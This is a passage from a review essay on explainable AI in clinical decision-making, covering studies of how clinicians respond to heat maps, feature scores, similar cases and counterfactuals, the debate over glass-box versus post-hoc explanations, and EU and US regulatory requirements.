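The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. They said they would either stop or ask for senior help with 92% of the unsafe ones. These doctors were much better at resisting bad advice than the participants in Jabbour's survey. But no group saw the recommendations without explanations, so the experiment can't show that the explanations caused this. The unsafe doses were also extreme, and an intensive-care doctor might have recognized them without any help.

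Eye-tracking gives some evidence about what information the physicians used. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed recordings from 19 of the 38 physicians. Their eyes settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the recommendation was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. The corresponding averages for the explanations were 94 and 75, with overlapping confidence intervals. Almost all the extra attention went to the recommendation, though the sample was too small to rule out a real increase in attention to the explanations.

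The physicians' ratings again didn't match their behaviour. They looked most at the influential training examples, relative to the space each explanation occupied on the screen, but rated them by far the least useful, at 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 4. They may have looked longer because the examples were hard to interpret. This is one of the few tests of sample importance with practising doctors, but all four explanations were on the screen at once, so the results can't isolate what the examples contributed.

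### How an explanation can miss an error

The invented patient shows why explanations may do little to expose wrong predictions. Of every 100 such patients, the 42 who won't deteriorate get the same alert, Shapley values and counterfactual as the 58 who will, so a doctor can tell the false alarms from the true ones only with information the model doesn't have.

*Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar case from a project convened by the UK's medicines regulator. A neural network trained on synthetic patient records to predict heart attacks classified one low-risk patient as high-risk with 97% confidence. LIME attributed the prediction to the patient's age, an irregular heartbeat, kidney disease, a previous stroke and high weight. Clinicians and regulators considered these reasons clinically valid, even though the prediction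 was wrong.

The researchers then asked eight other clinicians to judge ten patients, first alone and then with the network's prediction, its confidence and an explanation. Alone, most of the clinicians were right about the two patients the network got wrong, but wrong about four low-risk patients the network got right. An ideal explanation would have changed their minds about those four patients but not about the other two.

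Alattal and colleagues report that trust and accuracy rose overall, but that clinicians relied too much on the AI's suggestions. Because the predictions and explanations appeared together, either could have produced these effects. The network also made only two errors, which is too few to show how often clinicians would follow a wrong prediction.

An explanation is more likely to expose an error when the model has relied on something absurd. Jabbour's experiment tested explanations in that favourable case, but clinicians still followed the biased model. Some may not have understood the heat maps, and others may have trusted the model more simply because it came with an explanation. Nagendran and colleagues cite an experiment outside medicine in which explanations made people rely more on advice, but good explanations had no more effect than poor ones. They also cite a study of a tool for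 choosing psychiatric drugs, in which explanations did not protect clinicians from deliberately poor recommendations.

### Showing clinicians similar past cases

In a 2020 study in *Nature Medicine*, Philipp Tschandl and colleagues asked 302 readers, most of them doctors, to classify pictures of skin lesions with different kinds of help from a neural network. Readers' accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% when they saw the network's probability for each possible diagnosis, but did not improve significantly when they saw similar pictures with known diagnoses instead. Wrong probabilities misled readers at every level of experience, including experts.

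This result favours a plain prediction over similar cases, but it doesn't show what similar cases would add to a prediction, because readers never saw the two together. A reader who sees only pictures of similar cases has to work out the diagnosis from them, whereas the probabilities give the network's answer directly.

Drew Prinster and colleagues presented explanations together with advice in a 2024 experiment with 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists. The physicians read chest X-rays with suggestions from a simulated AI system, some of which were wrong. The software either marked the relevant part of the image or showed similar images from past patients. The physicians' accuracy was as follows:

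| Explanation | When the advice was right (%) | When the advice was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Marked area | 92.8 | 23.6 |
| Similar past images | 85.3 | 26.1 |

Marking the area helped physicians more when the advice was right. When it was wrong, most physicians made a wrong diagnosis with either explanation. However, no group saw the advice without an explanation, so the advice itself may have caused the low accuracy.

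Smaller studies found more favourable results for similar cases. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations. In one, 16 readers improved their accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9% after seeing similar cases. In another, ten clinicians made more accurate decisions when shown evidence for and against a diagnosis than when shown the usual single prediction. They also became better at trusting the system when it was right and doubting it when it was wrong.

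The reviewers suggest that such displays work because clinicians have to compare alternatives instead of looking passively at a highlighted area. The hypothesis is reasonable, but the evidence for it comes from very small groups. In another study in the review, six clinicians who saw medical attributes and prototypical examples became more confident in wrong predictions as well as right ones.

### Counterfactuals and clinical decisions

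In their review, Ud Din and colleagues list five studies that used counterfactuals. In the largest, a chest X-ray experiment by Mertes and colleagues, counterfactual images helped people much more than heat maps did. The reviewers rate this experiment as having a low risk of bias and treat it as some of the strongest evidence for example-based explanations.

However, nearly all the participants were laypeople, and they predicted the detector's answers instead of diagnosing patients. Someone can get better at predicting a detector's answers without getting better at noticing when those answers are wrong. The experiment also had no group that worked without an explanation. It supports counterfactuals as a way to understand a detector, but provides no direct evidence that they improve a doctor's decisions.

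The surveys of clinicians' preferences also don't show whether explanations improve decisions, because they were mainly about trust and understanding. In a direct test, doctors could see the invented hospital's alerts with or without the statement "with a normal respiratory rate, there would have been no alert". Some patients' respiratory rates would be recorded incorrectly. If the statement helps, doctors who see it should find more of the wrong readings without dismissing more of the true alerts.

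### Counting the positive studies

On a simple count, most studies that measured clinicians' decisions favour explanations. Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies, 34 of which explicitly measured these decisions. They classified 23 of the 34 as positive, six as mixed, four as showing no effect and one as negative.

Many of these studies can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction, because the reviewers accepted either no explanation or no AI as the baseline. One study asked 35 neurosurgeons to diagnose 25 brain scans, first without AI, then with the AI's prediction, and then with a heat map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heat map. The review cites the whole rise as a positive result, although the heat map added only 0.8 points, which wasn't statistically significant.

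The neurosurgeons also saw the heat map last, after more time with the case, so even a significant gain at that point might have come from a second look at the case rather than from the heat map. The heat maps prompted some harmful changes, as 31% of the decisions that neurosurgeons changed after seeing them were wrong.

Some studies measured decisions by how closely clinicians agreed with the AI, so a doctor who accepted every wrong prediction would score very well. Nearly two-thirds of the studies had ten or fewer evaluators, and the reviewers rated only eight of the 51 as having a low risk of bias. The review counts 861 clinicians, but 118 of them, about one in seven, were the mostly lay participants in the experiment by Mertes's team.

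Several of the more informative studies found that explanations added little or did harm:

| Participants | What the researchers added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 35 neurosurgeons | Heat maps, after a prediction | No significant gain in accuracy |
| 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer | Increasingly detailed explanations | Lower accuracy than with the simplest AI display |
| 16 orthopaedists | Coloured heat maps, with a prediction | No gain in accuracy |
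| 92 radiologists | Heat maps, with or without numerical attributes | No reduction in reliance on wrong advice |

The reviewers excluded the study of 92 radiologists from their counts because its researchers designed the explanations by hand instead of generating them from a model. The study still shows how radiologists respond to such displays, and with 2,760 decisions it is much larger than most of the studies the review includes.

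*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider field of 140 studies, 53 of which involved explanations or displays of uncertainty. Visual or case-based explanations improved interpretability and accuracy in 38 of the 53, while some formats increased mental effort or encouraged overreliance in 22. These counts add up to 60, so at least seven studies reported both kinds of result. A display can therefore both help and harm, as the persuasive explanation did in the invented hospital.

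The broader review has the same baseline problem, because its direct comparisons of performance are between clinicians with AI and clinicians without it. Its finding that 86% of all the studies were positive is therefore evidence about AI assistance in general, but provides little evidence about explanations.

### Measuring overreliance

Fewer studies have examined overreliance, and their results are less encouraging. Ud Din and colleagues found only six imaging studies that explicitly tested whether explanations made AI advice safer to use. Two were positive, one was mixed, one found no effect and two were negative. Both positive studies used displays designed to make clinicians question the prediction.

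One of the two negative results is weaker than it looks. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, ten clinicians used AI predictions of whether a patient would need hospital care, with several kinds of explanation. They followed the AI 86% of the time on average, which the paper describes as a sign of possible overreliance. But that rate would be about right if the AI were correct 86% of the time. A much better measure would be how often clinicians followed wrong predictions when they saw an explanation, compared with when they saw none.

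In the other negative study, on breast cancer, more detailed explanations reduced accuracy. This is stronger evidence because the researchers compared the explanations with a simpler AI display. More detail also made the display harder to understand and did not affect trust, so the clinicians may have been confused rather than persuaded.

Testing overreliance also requires enough errors. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 22 general practitioners to diagnose lung diseases with a conversational AI system that presented its explanations as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. The researchers also varied how often the system gave wrong suggestions. The doctors' accuracy was 97.5% with the more reliable system and 95.5% with the less reliable one, and the form of explanation made no significant difference.

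Accuracy was so close to 100% that no explanation could have improved it much. Doctors trusted highlighted text most, found the decision tree least demanding and took longest with the flowchart. These differences don't show which form of explanation would best protect a doctor from a harder error, and the experiment had no group without an explanation.

### Where explanations seem to help

Some of the better results come from doctors working outside their own speciality. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* found that physicians who don't specialise in reading X-rays gained considerably from correct advice with an explanation, while radiologists gained less. An emergency doctor working at night without a radiologist might benefit in the same way.

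However, the finding concerns correct advice, and the doctors who benefit most from a convincing explanation may also be the least able to recognize a bad one. In the simulated ward, junior doctors handled this risk by requesting a second opinion in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for senior doctors, and they stopped or escalated about as many unsafe recommendations as the senior doctors did.

A marked area on an image may also help by showing the doctor where to look, even if it is a poor account of the network's calculation. If the software predicts a fracture and marks a spot on the bone, the doctor can check whether the fracture is there. A bar chart of age, lactate and breathing adds less to a prediction of deterioration, because the doctor already has those values and cannot see deterioration that hasn't happened yet.

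*Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* studied this kind of checking with chest X-rays that might show fluid around the lungs. Its title states the main finding. Participants saw 18 correct AI recommendations and six incorrect ones, but the incorrect ones always came with the same X-rays. If participants looked at those X-rays differently, the reason could be that the images were harder to read, not that the advice was wrong. Using two groups of participants, and giving one group correct advice on the X-rays where the other got incorrect advice, would solve this problem.

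Explanations in medical terms may work better than heat maps for some tasks. Ud Din and colleagues describe three small studies of prostate scans. In two of them, with ten radiologists each, heat maps and similar methods did not help, and in one of these the radiologists complained that the maps marked the wrong places. In the third, seven radiologists scored the scans more accurately when they used an interactive display based on medical concepts. The studies also differed in design, so this is only weak evidence that the type of explanation made the difference.

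### Decisions about real patients

Clinicians have rarely used explanations in experiments with real patients. Ud Din and colleagues found four studies conducted during real or nearly real care. In one, 45 emergency physicians received an accurate model's predictions with Grad-CAM heat maps while reading chest X-rays for Covid-19, but did not change their diagnoses. The predictions had no effect either, so the result may have more to do with how the physicians used the software than with the heat maps.

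Another of the four reported significantly better diagnoses at three medical centres. A third, at six hospitals, tested explanations of fetal ultrasound scans that pointed out anatomical landmarks and problems with image quality. Clinicians judged these explanations useful in about three-quarters of cases. This suggests that clinicians may accept such explanations, but doesn't show that the explanations improved their decisions.

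No study in the review measured whether patients did better because their clinicians had seen an explanation. None followed clinicians long enough to find out whether they learn to recognize misleading explanations or stop reading explanations.

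## Should high-stakes medicine rely on post-hoc explanations?

Hospitals have to choose what to display beside a prediction before anyone knows whether explanations help patients. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, a philosophical paper on opaque models in medicine, Grote examines three options. The most common is to add post-hoc explanations. The second, known as reliabilism, is to trust a model because tests show it is accurate, even if nobody can follow its calculation. The third is to use a glass-box model from the start.

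### Can an explanation justify a decision about one patient?

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that it can't. Their case runs roughly as follows:

1. Current methods can describe how a model behaves in general, but they are unreliable for individual predictions.
2. Clinicians often can't tell whether the explanation of an individual prediction makes sense, so they fall back on intuition.
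3. Hospitals should therefore base their trust on validation, which means testing the model's accuracy thoroughly on patients outside its training data.

The claim about individual predictions is too broad, because a counterfactual can describe the model's behavior exactly. MIT News, quoting *Fortune*'s account of research that Ghassemi co-wrote, adds that some explanations of individual decisions are superficial. That criticism fits a true counterfactual better, because it can't show the doctor whether the alert is right.

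Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that the problem of intuition mostly affects images, because a single pixel has no meaning. If a heat map highlights a kidney, the doctor can't know whether the network recognized a kidney or something else in the same place. Each feature in a health record has a clear meaning, so a doctor who sees that body mass index and glucose drove a prediction can consider whether that is sensible.

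This reply is only partly convincing. A doctor can recheck a lactate result more easily than a patch of pixels. But knowing what lactate is doesn't show how the model used it, and a single score hides the effect of lactate's combinations with other features.

Boris Babic and colleagues worry that explanations make doctors overconfident. According to HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*, they call the result "ersatz understanding" because readers falsely believe they understand the model better.

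Validation can't justify an individual decision either. It can show that about 58 of every 100 patients like this one deteriorate, but not whether this patient will. It can also miss a fault that affects few people. In Koh and Liang's readmission data, 24 of about 20,000 patients were children under ten. A model that got all of these children wrong instead of right would lose only 0.12 percentage points of overall accuracy. Testers would notice only if they checked children separately, whereas Koh and Liang found the problem directly from an influence score.

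### The case for glass-box models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that hospitals and courts should use models that people can read instead of relying on post-hoc explanations. Her argument holds only if readable models are accurate enough and explanations of opaque models are a poor substitute for them.

For the second premise, she argues that if an explanation matched the model completely, nobody would need the model, because the explanation could make the predictions. An explanation that doesn't match completely must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and the reader doesn't know when.

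Even an explanation that reproduces all of a model's predictions may use different features from the model. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple formula to its scores, found that the formula depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a formula that uses race can imitate a model that doesn't. Similarly, on the ward where high lactate and fast breathing always occur together, an explanation that mentions only lactate could reproduce every prediction of a model that uses only respiratory rate.

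The dilemma is an objection only to explanations that try to imitate the whole model, not to those that make a smaller claim. "With a normal respiratory rate, the risk would be 46" is entirely true of the invented model, even though nobody could rebuild the risk table from it.

Rudin also objects that such partial accounts can leave out what matters. She shows two heat maps for one photograph of a dog, one meant to show the evidence for a Siberian husky and the other the evidence for a transverse flute. They look almost the same. A radiologist who sees only the map for the predicted diagnosis cannot tell whether the maps for other diagnoses would look similar. Showing the map for the next most likely diagnosis as well would be an easy check.

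She also argues that people make more mistakes when using complicated models. COMPAS needs more than 130 items of information. If staff mistype 1% of them, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error, compared with 3% for a model that needs three items. This is a good reason to prefer models with few inputs, but it is weaker for hospital software that takes its inputs directly from electronic records. A readable formula with 130 features would also have the same problem.

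### Does a readable model cost accuracy?

Many researchers assume that models become less accurate as they become easier to explain. Rudin reproduces a well-known chart from a US defence research agency that shows a smooth decline of this kind, and points out that it isn't based on data. In her experience, simple and complex models usually perform about equally well on carefully prepared tables of meaningful features.

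Her example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. The larger gains came from reading the models, finding errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose, and trying again. The most accurate final models were simple. She also reports that three rules based on age and past crimes predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS.

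Medical evidence on tabular data mostly suggests that readable models can predict about as well as complex ones. Cinà and colleagues cite a stroke model that matched the most accurate machine-learning methods and was as readable as an ordinary clinical score, and Lenhof and colleagues found simple models competitive for predicting drug response. In the pneumonia project, however, neural networks were clearly more accurate than logistic regression. Logistic regression is among the simplest readable models, so a more flexible one might have done better. Rudin also objects to comparisons on a fixed dataset because they leave out what developers learn by reading the model.

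For tabular data, a developer who wants to use an opaque model should first try hard to build a readable one. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) says that most people never try. It also doubts that a high-stakes decision ever requires an opaque model. That doubt goes further than the evidence, because a list of successful readable models can't rule out exceptions.

Rudin's position is harder to defend for images, where she accepts that deep learning has brought major gains. She says developers can still build some kinds of interpretability into an image model without losing accuracy, and mentions reasoning from cases as one approach for complex problems. Such a network might classify an X-ray by comparing it with stored examples, and show the radiologist which ones it matched. The radiologist could follow that last step, but the measure of similarity would still be learned, so nobody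 could read the whole calculation the way a doctor can read the risk table.

Rudin writes that she has never come across a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box. The fields she lists are health care, criminal justice, energy and finance, where data often come in tables, so her experience is weaker evidence about radiology or pathology.

### Treatments that nobody can explain

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued against requiring explanations from medical AI, citing cases such as aspirin, which doctors prescribed for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. He argued that because doctors' knowledge of causes is incomplete, a theory of why a treatment should work is often less reliable than a trial showing that it does. For example, surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from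 returning, but trials eventually proved them wrong.

On this view, a hospital should find out how accurate a model is at a specific task, compare it with the alternatives, and use it only for that task. Choosing a less accurate model because it is simpler means missing diagnoses or sending healthy people for unnecessary tests. London thinks the pneumonia model illustrates his point, because its predictions for asthma patients were accurate and using them for a different task was the danger. This is a fair description of the error, but the developers noticed it in a model they could read.

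Cinà and colleagues reject the comparison between AI and drugs. They think AI is more like an X-ray machine, which hospitals allow only specialists to operate because someone has to understand how it can fail. They add that even when a treatment works, medicine should regard the lack of an explanation as a gap in knowledge.

Unlike aspirin's chemical composition, a model's accuracy can change with a hospital's patients, equipment and policies. In the Southampton discharge study, the year of admission was one of the more important features, so a trial from two years earlier might not reflect how well the same model performs today. An explanation can sometimes show signs of a decline in accuracy before enough outcomes have accumulated to measure it.

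Some ethicists agree with London that models should be judged by what happens to patients, but still prefer readable models in some cases because a prediction helps only if clinicians respond to it well. Suppose, with invented figures, that an opaque model detects 80 of every 100 patients who will deteriorate and a readable one detects 75. If clinicians act on 70% of the opaque model's correct alerts and 80% of the readable model's, they help 56 patients with the opaque model and 60 with the readable one. If they act on the same share of correct alerts from both, the opaque model helps more patients.

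The argument therefore depends on how much readability changes clinicians' behaviour. The experiments with doctors provide little evidence about glass-box models because they mostly tested post-hoc explanations, which don't reliably improve decisions.

### One safeguard among several

Cinà and colleagues reply to seven criticisms of explainable AI and conclude that none is decisive. They don't defend every explanation, and they agree with Rudin that developers should use a simple, readable model whenever possible. They also accept that explanations can't replace clinical trials, but argue that hospitals can have both and that the need for explanations depends on the application. A model that predicts complications may need an explanation if doctors have to judge its reasons, while software that reconstructs scans faster may not.

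They answer the objection that people misuse explanations by arguing that researchers also misuse p-values, the usual measure of statistical significance, and nobody thinks this is a good reason to abandon significance testing. They propose training users instead. But the people who misuse p-values are often trained researchers, so the comparison also suggests that training may achieve little.

They expect doctors to treat an explanation as one piece of evidence among others, as doctors already do when a scan shows what looks like an infected mass but blood tests show no sign of infection. The comparison is reasonable, but a doctor can look up how often a blood test is wrong. Vendors would have to publish similar error rates for their explanations before doctors could weigh those explanations the same way.

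Cinà, Röber and colleagues have come to make more cautious claims for explainable AI. In *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022), an earlier version of the article, they called it "our main tool against loss of control", but in the published article they call it "a useful tool". They also claimed in the earlier version that developers discard the vast majority of models before testing because explanations show they are implausible, whereas in the published article they say only that this may happen.

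*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* similarly argues that even an approximate explanation can help clinicians understand how a model behaves, make more accurate decisions with it and justify those decisions. The claim about accuracy is the easiest to test, and the trials don't yet support it as a general rule.

### Auditing, treating and justifying

Much of this disagreement disappears once the purpose of the explanation is clear. Explanations are easiest to defend when developers use them to audit a model during development. A developer who sees a suspicious feature or an oddly influential patient can investigate for days, rerun the model on altered data or retrain it. A misleading explanation at this stage wastes time but doesn't directly affect a patient's care. Cinà and colleagues suggest that developers could also use explanations to reject implausible models before an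 expensive trial, or to choose which patient characteristics to balance between a trial's groups.

An audit that finds no problem is weaker evidence than one that finds a problem. Markus and colleagues stress that explanations can't guarantee that a model is fair, robust or private. They also list discovery as a reason to want explanations, since a pattern a model finds might suggest a new drug or a clinical trial. That use is fairly safe because researchers would test the pattern before anyone relied on it.

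A doctor at the bedside has only minutes and usually can't investigate the model. A feature score can still suggest what to recheck, and the recheck is informative even if the score was unfaithful. Trusting the alert because of its explanation is riskier, because a false alert can come with an equally convincing explanation.

Justifying a decision to a patient takes a different kind of explanation. If a doctor moves the invented patient to intensive care, "the software gave your age 22 points" is a correct but poor reason to give. A better one is that the alert prompted an examination, which found signs of infection. The doctor should also be able to say how well the model has performed for similar patients. An unfaithful explanation would be worse than none here, because it would give the patient a false account of the decision that they could not check.

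Ploug and Holm (2025) argue in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* that current concepts of explainability can't accommodate patients' interests. Feature scores and counterfactuals describe the model, but a patient deciding whether to accept a treatment needs to know its benefits, risks and alternatives.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules, but its main duties don't yet apply to medical devices. Kourounis, Gilbert and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, explain that medical AI counts as high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it. This covers most AI medical devices, including all software used to diagnose or treat an individual patient. They give August 2027 as the starting date, but a 2026 amendment, part of the Digital Omnibus package, has postponed it. According to Günther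 and colleagues, the requirements will now apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, including medical devices, and from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone uses listed in the Act's Annex III.

| Rule | What it requires | Does it cover a hospital's deterioration model? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | The provider must make the system clear enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately | Yes, from 2 August 2028, if it is a high-risk medical device |
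| AI Act, Article 14 | The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it | Yes, from the same date |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The organization using the system must explain its role in a decision, and the decision's main elements, to a person seriously affected | Only if the use is also listed in Annex III |
| General Data Protection Regulation, Articles 15 and 22 | An organization must give people some explanation of decisions made solely by automated means | Not normally, if a doctor makes the decision |

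Article 13 concerns what the vendor tells the hospital and its staff. The instructions must include, where applicable, the system characteristics relevant to explaining its output and the information users need to interpret that output. A vendor could try to meet this duty with a glass-box model and clear instructions, without any post-hoc explanation.

Article 86 does not cover systems that count as high-risk only because they are medical devices, so a patient could not use it to demand an explanation of such a device's role. The data-protection rule is also narrow, although the EU's Court of Justice addressed the duty to explain automated decisions in a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet.

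Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, the US Food and Drug Administration does not regulate some software that supports clinicians' decisions as a medical device. To qualify for this exemption, the software must meet several conditions, one of which is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. This requirement applies only to software seeking the exemption, not to all medical devices.

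None of these rules requires feature importance, sample importance or a counterfactual. European standards bodies are still writing the technical standards for the AI Act. Once the EU publishes references to them, vendors who follow them will be presumed to comply, so the standards could matter more in practice than the general wording of Article 13. In their 2022 version, Cinà and colleagues suggested that guidelines allow explanation methods without prescribing one, and require developers to say why they chose theirs. This seems sensible, because requiring SHAP scores from everyone would not ensure that anyone could interpret them.

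### Explanation cards

Günther and colleagues think their explanation cards could help vendors comply with Article 13. A card accompanies an explanation and lists what the reader may and may not conclude from it. They want to move the responsibility for working out these limits from the doctor to the vendor, who has the model and can run the necessary tests.

Their medical example is a model that predicts chronic heart disease. A 43-year-old patient has a SHAP score of −0.22 for age, and a chart of other patients' scores shows values near zero at age 53. These scores don't establish that similar patients have similar scores, that this patient would have a higher predicted risk at 53, or that predicted risk rises with age in general, though a doctor might conclude all three. The researchers show a case in which the age scores of similar patients rise with age even though the model's prediction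 for the patient falls. Changing the age also changes the scores of other features, such as chest pain during exercise, and the chart for age doesn't include those changes.

The software makes the card as follows:

1. Find the 50 patients most similar to this one, and state the range of values they cover.
2. Plot their SHAP scores for age against their ages, and fit a curve through the points.
3. Rerun the model for each of them at other ages, and draw the largest and smallest changes in the prediction as dotted lines.

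If the dotted lines lie close to the curve, the doctor can read the curve as the approximate effect of age on the prediction for patients like this one. If they are far apart, the card includes a warning against reading the curve this way.

A simplified card for the invented hospital would show that, among patients over 75, high lactate adds 6 points to the predicted risk whether or not the patient is breathing fast, so the card's two lines would coincide. Among patients of all ages, high lactate adds between 6 and 30 points, so the card would include a warning that no single number describes its effect.

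The researchers also prove a guarantee. Suppose that similar patients with the same value for a feature have nearly the same score for it, with a typical spread of s points, and that this holds for all d features. Then a simple sum of one curve per feature reproduces the model's predictions in that region with

typical error ≤ d × s

The error and the spread are both root mean squares. With 3 features and a spread of 1 point, the error is at most 3 points. With 13 features, the bound rises to 13 points, which is too loose to reassure a doctor. The dotted lines are more useful because they come from running the model.

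Cards would prevent some of the misreadings that have made feature scores unreliable in practice. But the cards don't show whether the prediction is correct, and rerunning the model with the patient's age changed can create unrealistic patients. The vendor also chooses how many similar patients to include, so a hospital should be able to repeat the test with a wider group. Günther and colleagues admit that the SHAP card is more technical than their card for counterfactuals, and they leave testing with users to future work. Some doctors may also not have time to read a card along with the bar chart it qualifies.

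### Reporting uncertainty

Cinà and colleagues point to research on measuring the uncertainty of Shapley values as another safeguard. It matters which kind of uncertainty the display reports, and sampling error is the simplest kind. If KernelSHAP estimated the invented patient's scores from a small sample, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 4 points, age (22) would rank below respiratory rate (16) in about one run in seven. Averaging 16 runs would reduce the standard deviation to 1 point and almost eliminate such reversals.

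More computing can't remove the uncertainty from having few patients. The predicted risk of 58% is based on 12 patients, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 32% to 81%. If the other seven rows of the risk table stay fixed, each feature's Shapley value changes by a third of any change in that risk. Lactate's Shapley value could therefore be anywhere from about 1 to 18. A display that reported "10, plus or minus 1" after many runs of KernelSHAP would badly mislead readers about the evidence, because that range measures only the error in the calculation.

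If a display has room for only one interval, it should be the one for the risk.

### Testing explanations before showing them

Vendors could also test an explanation on clinicians before displaying it, as they would test the model, but such tests are rare in research. The review *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* found that no study using SHAP, LIME or similar methods had fully validated its explanations with clinicians. Two studies compared a model with clinicians or expert judgement, but neither used an explicit explanation method. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* reports a shortage of prospective studies in its field and describes explainable AI as largely a "conceptual safeguard".

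Developers often don't decide what an explanation is for. *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* observes that many papers measure whether people understand an explanation or find it intuitive, without naming a task the explanation should help them do. For a deterioration alert, the task might be to reject false alarms without missing real ones. Developers could then compare how well clinicians who see the explanation do this with how well clinicians who see only the prediction do.

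Such a test is feasible but not easy. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 50% in the share of wrong predictions that clinicians reject, researchers would need about 390 decisions about wrong predictions in each group, and more if each clinician makes many of them. If the model is right 80% of the time, each group would have to review nearly 2,000 ordinary cases to see that many errors. Researchers could use far fewer cases by including a higher proportion of errors, provided they don't tell the clinicians how many to expect.
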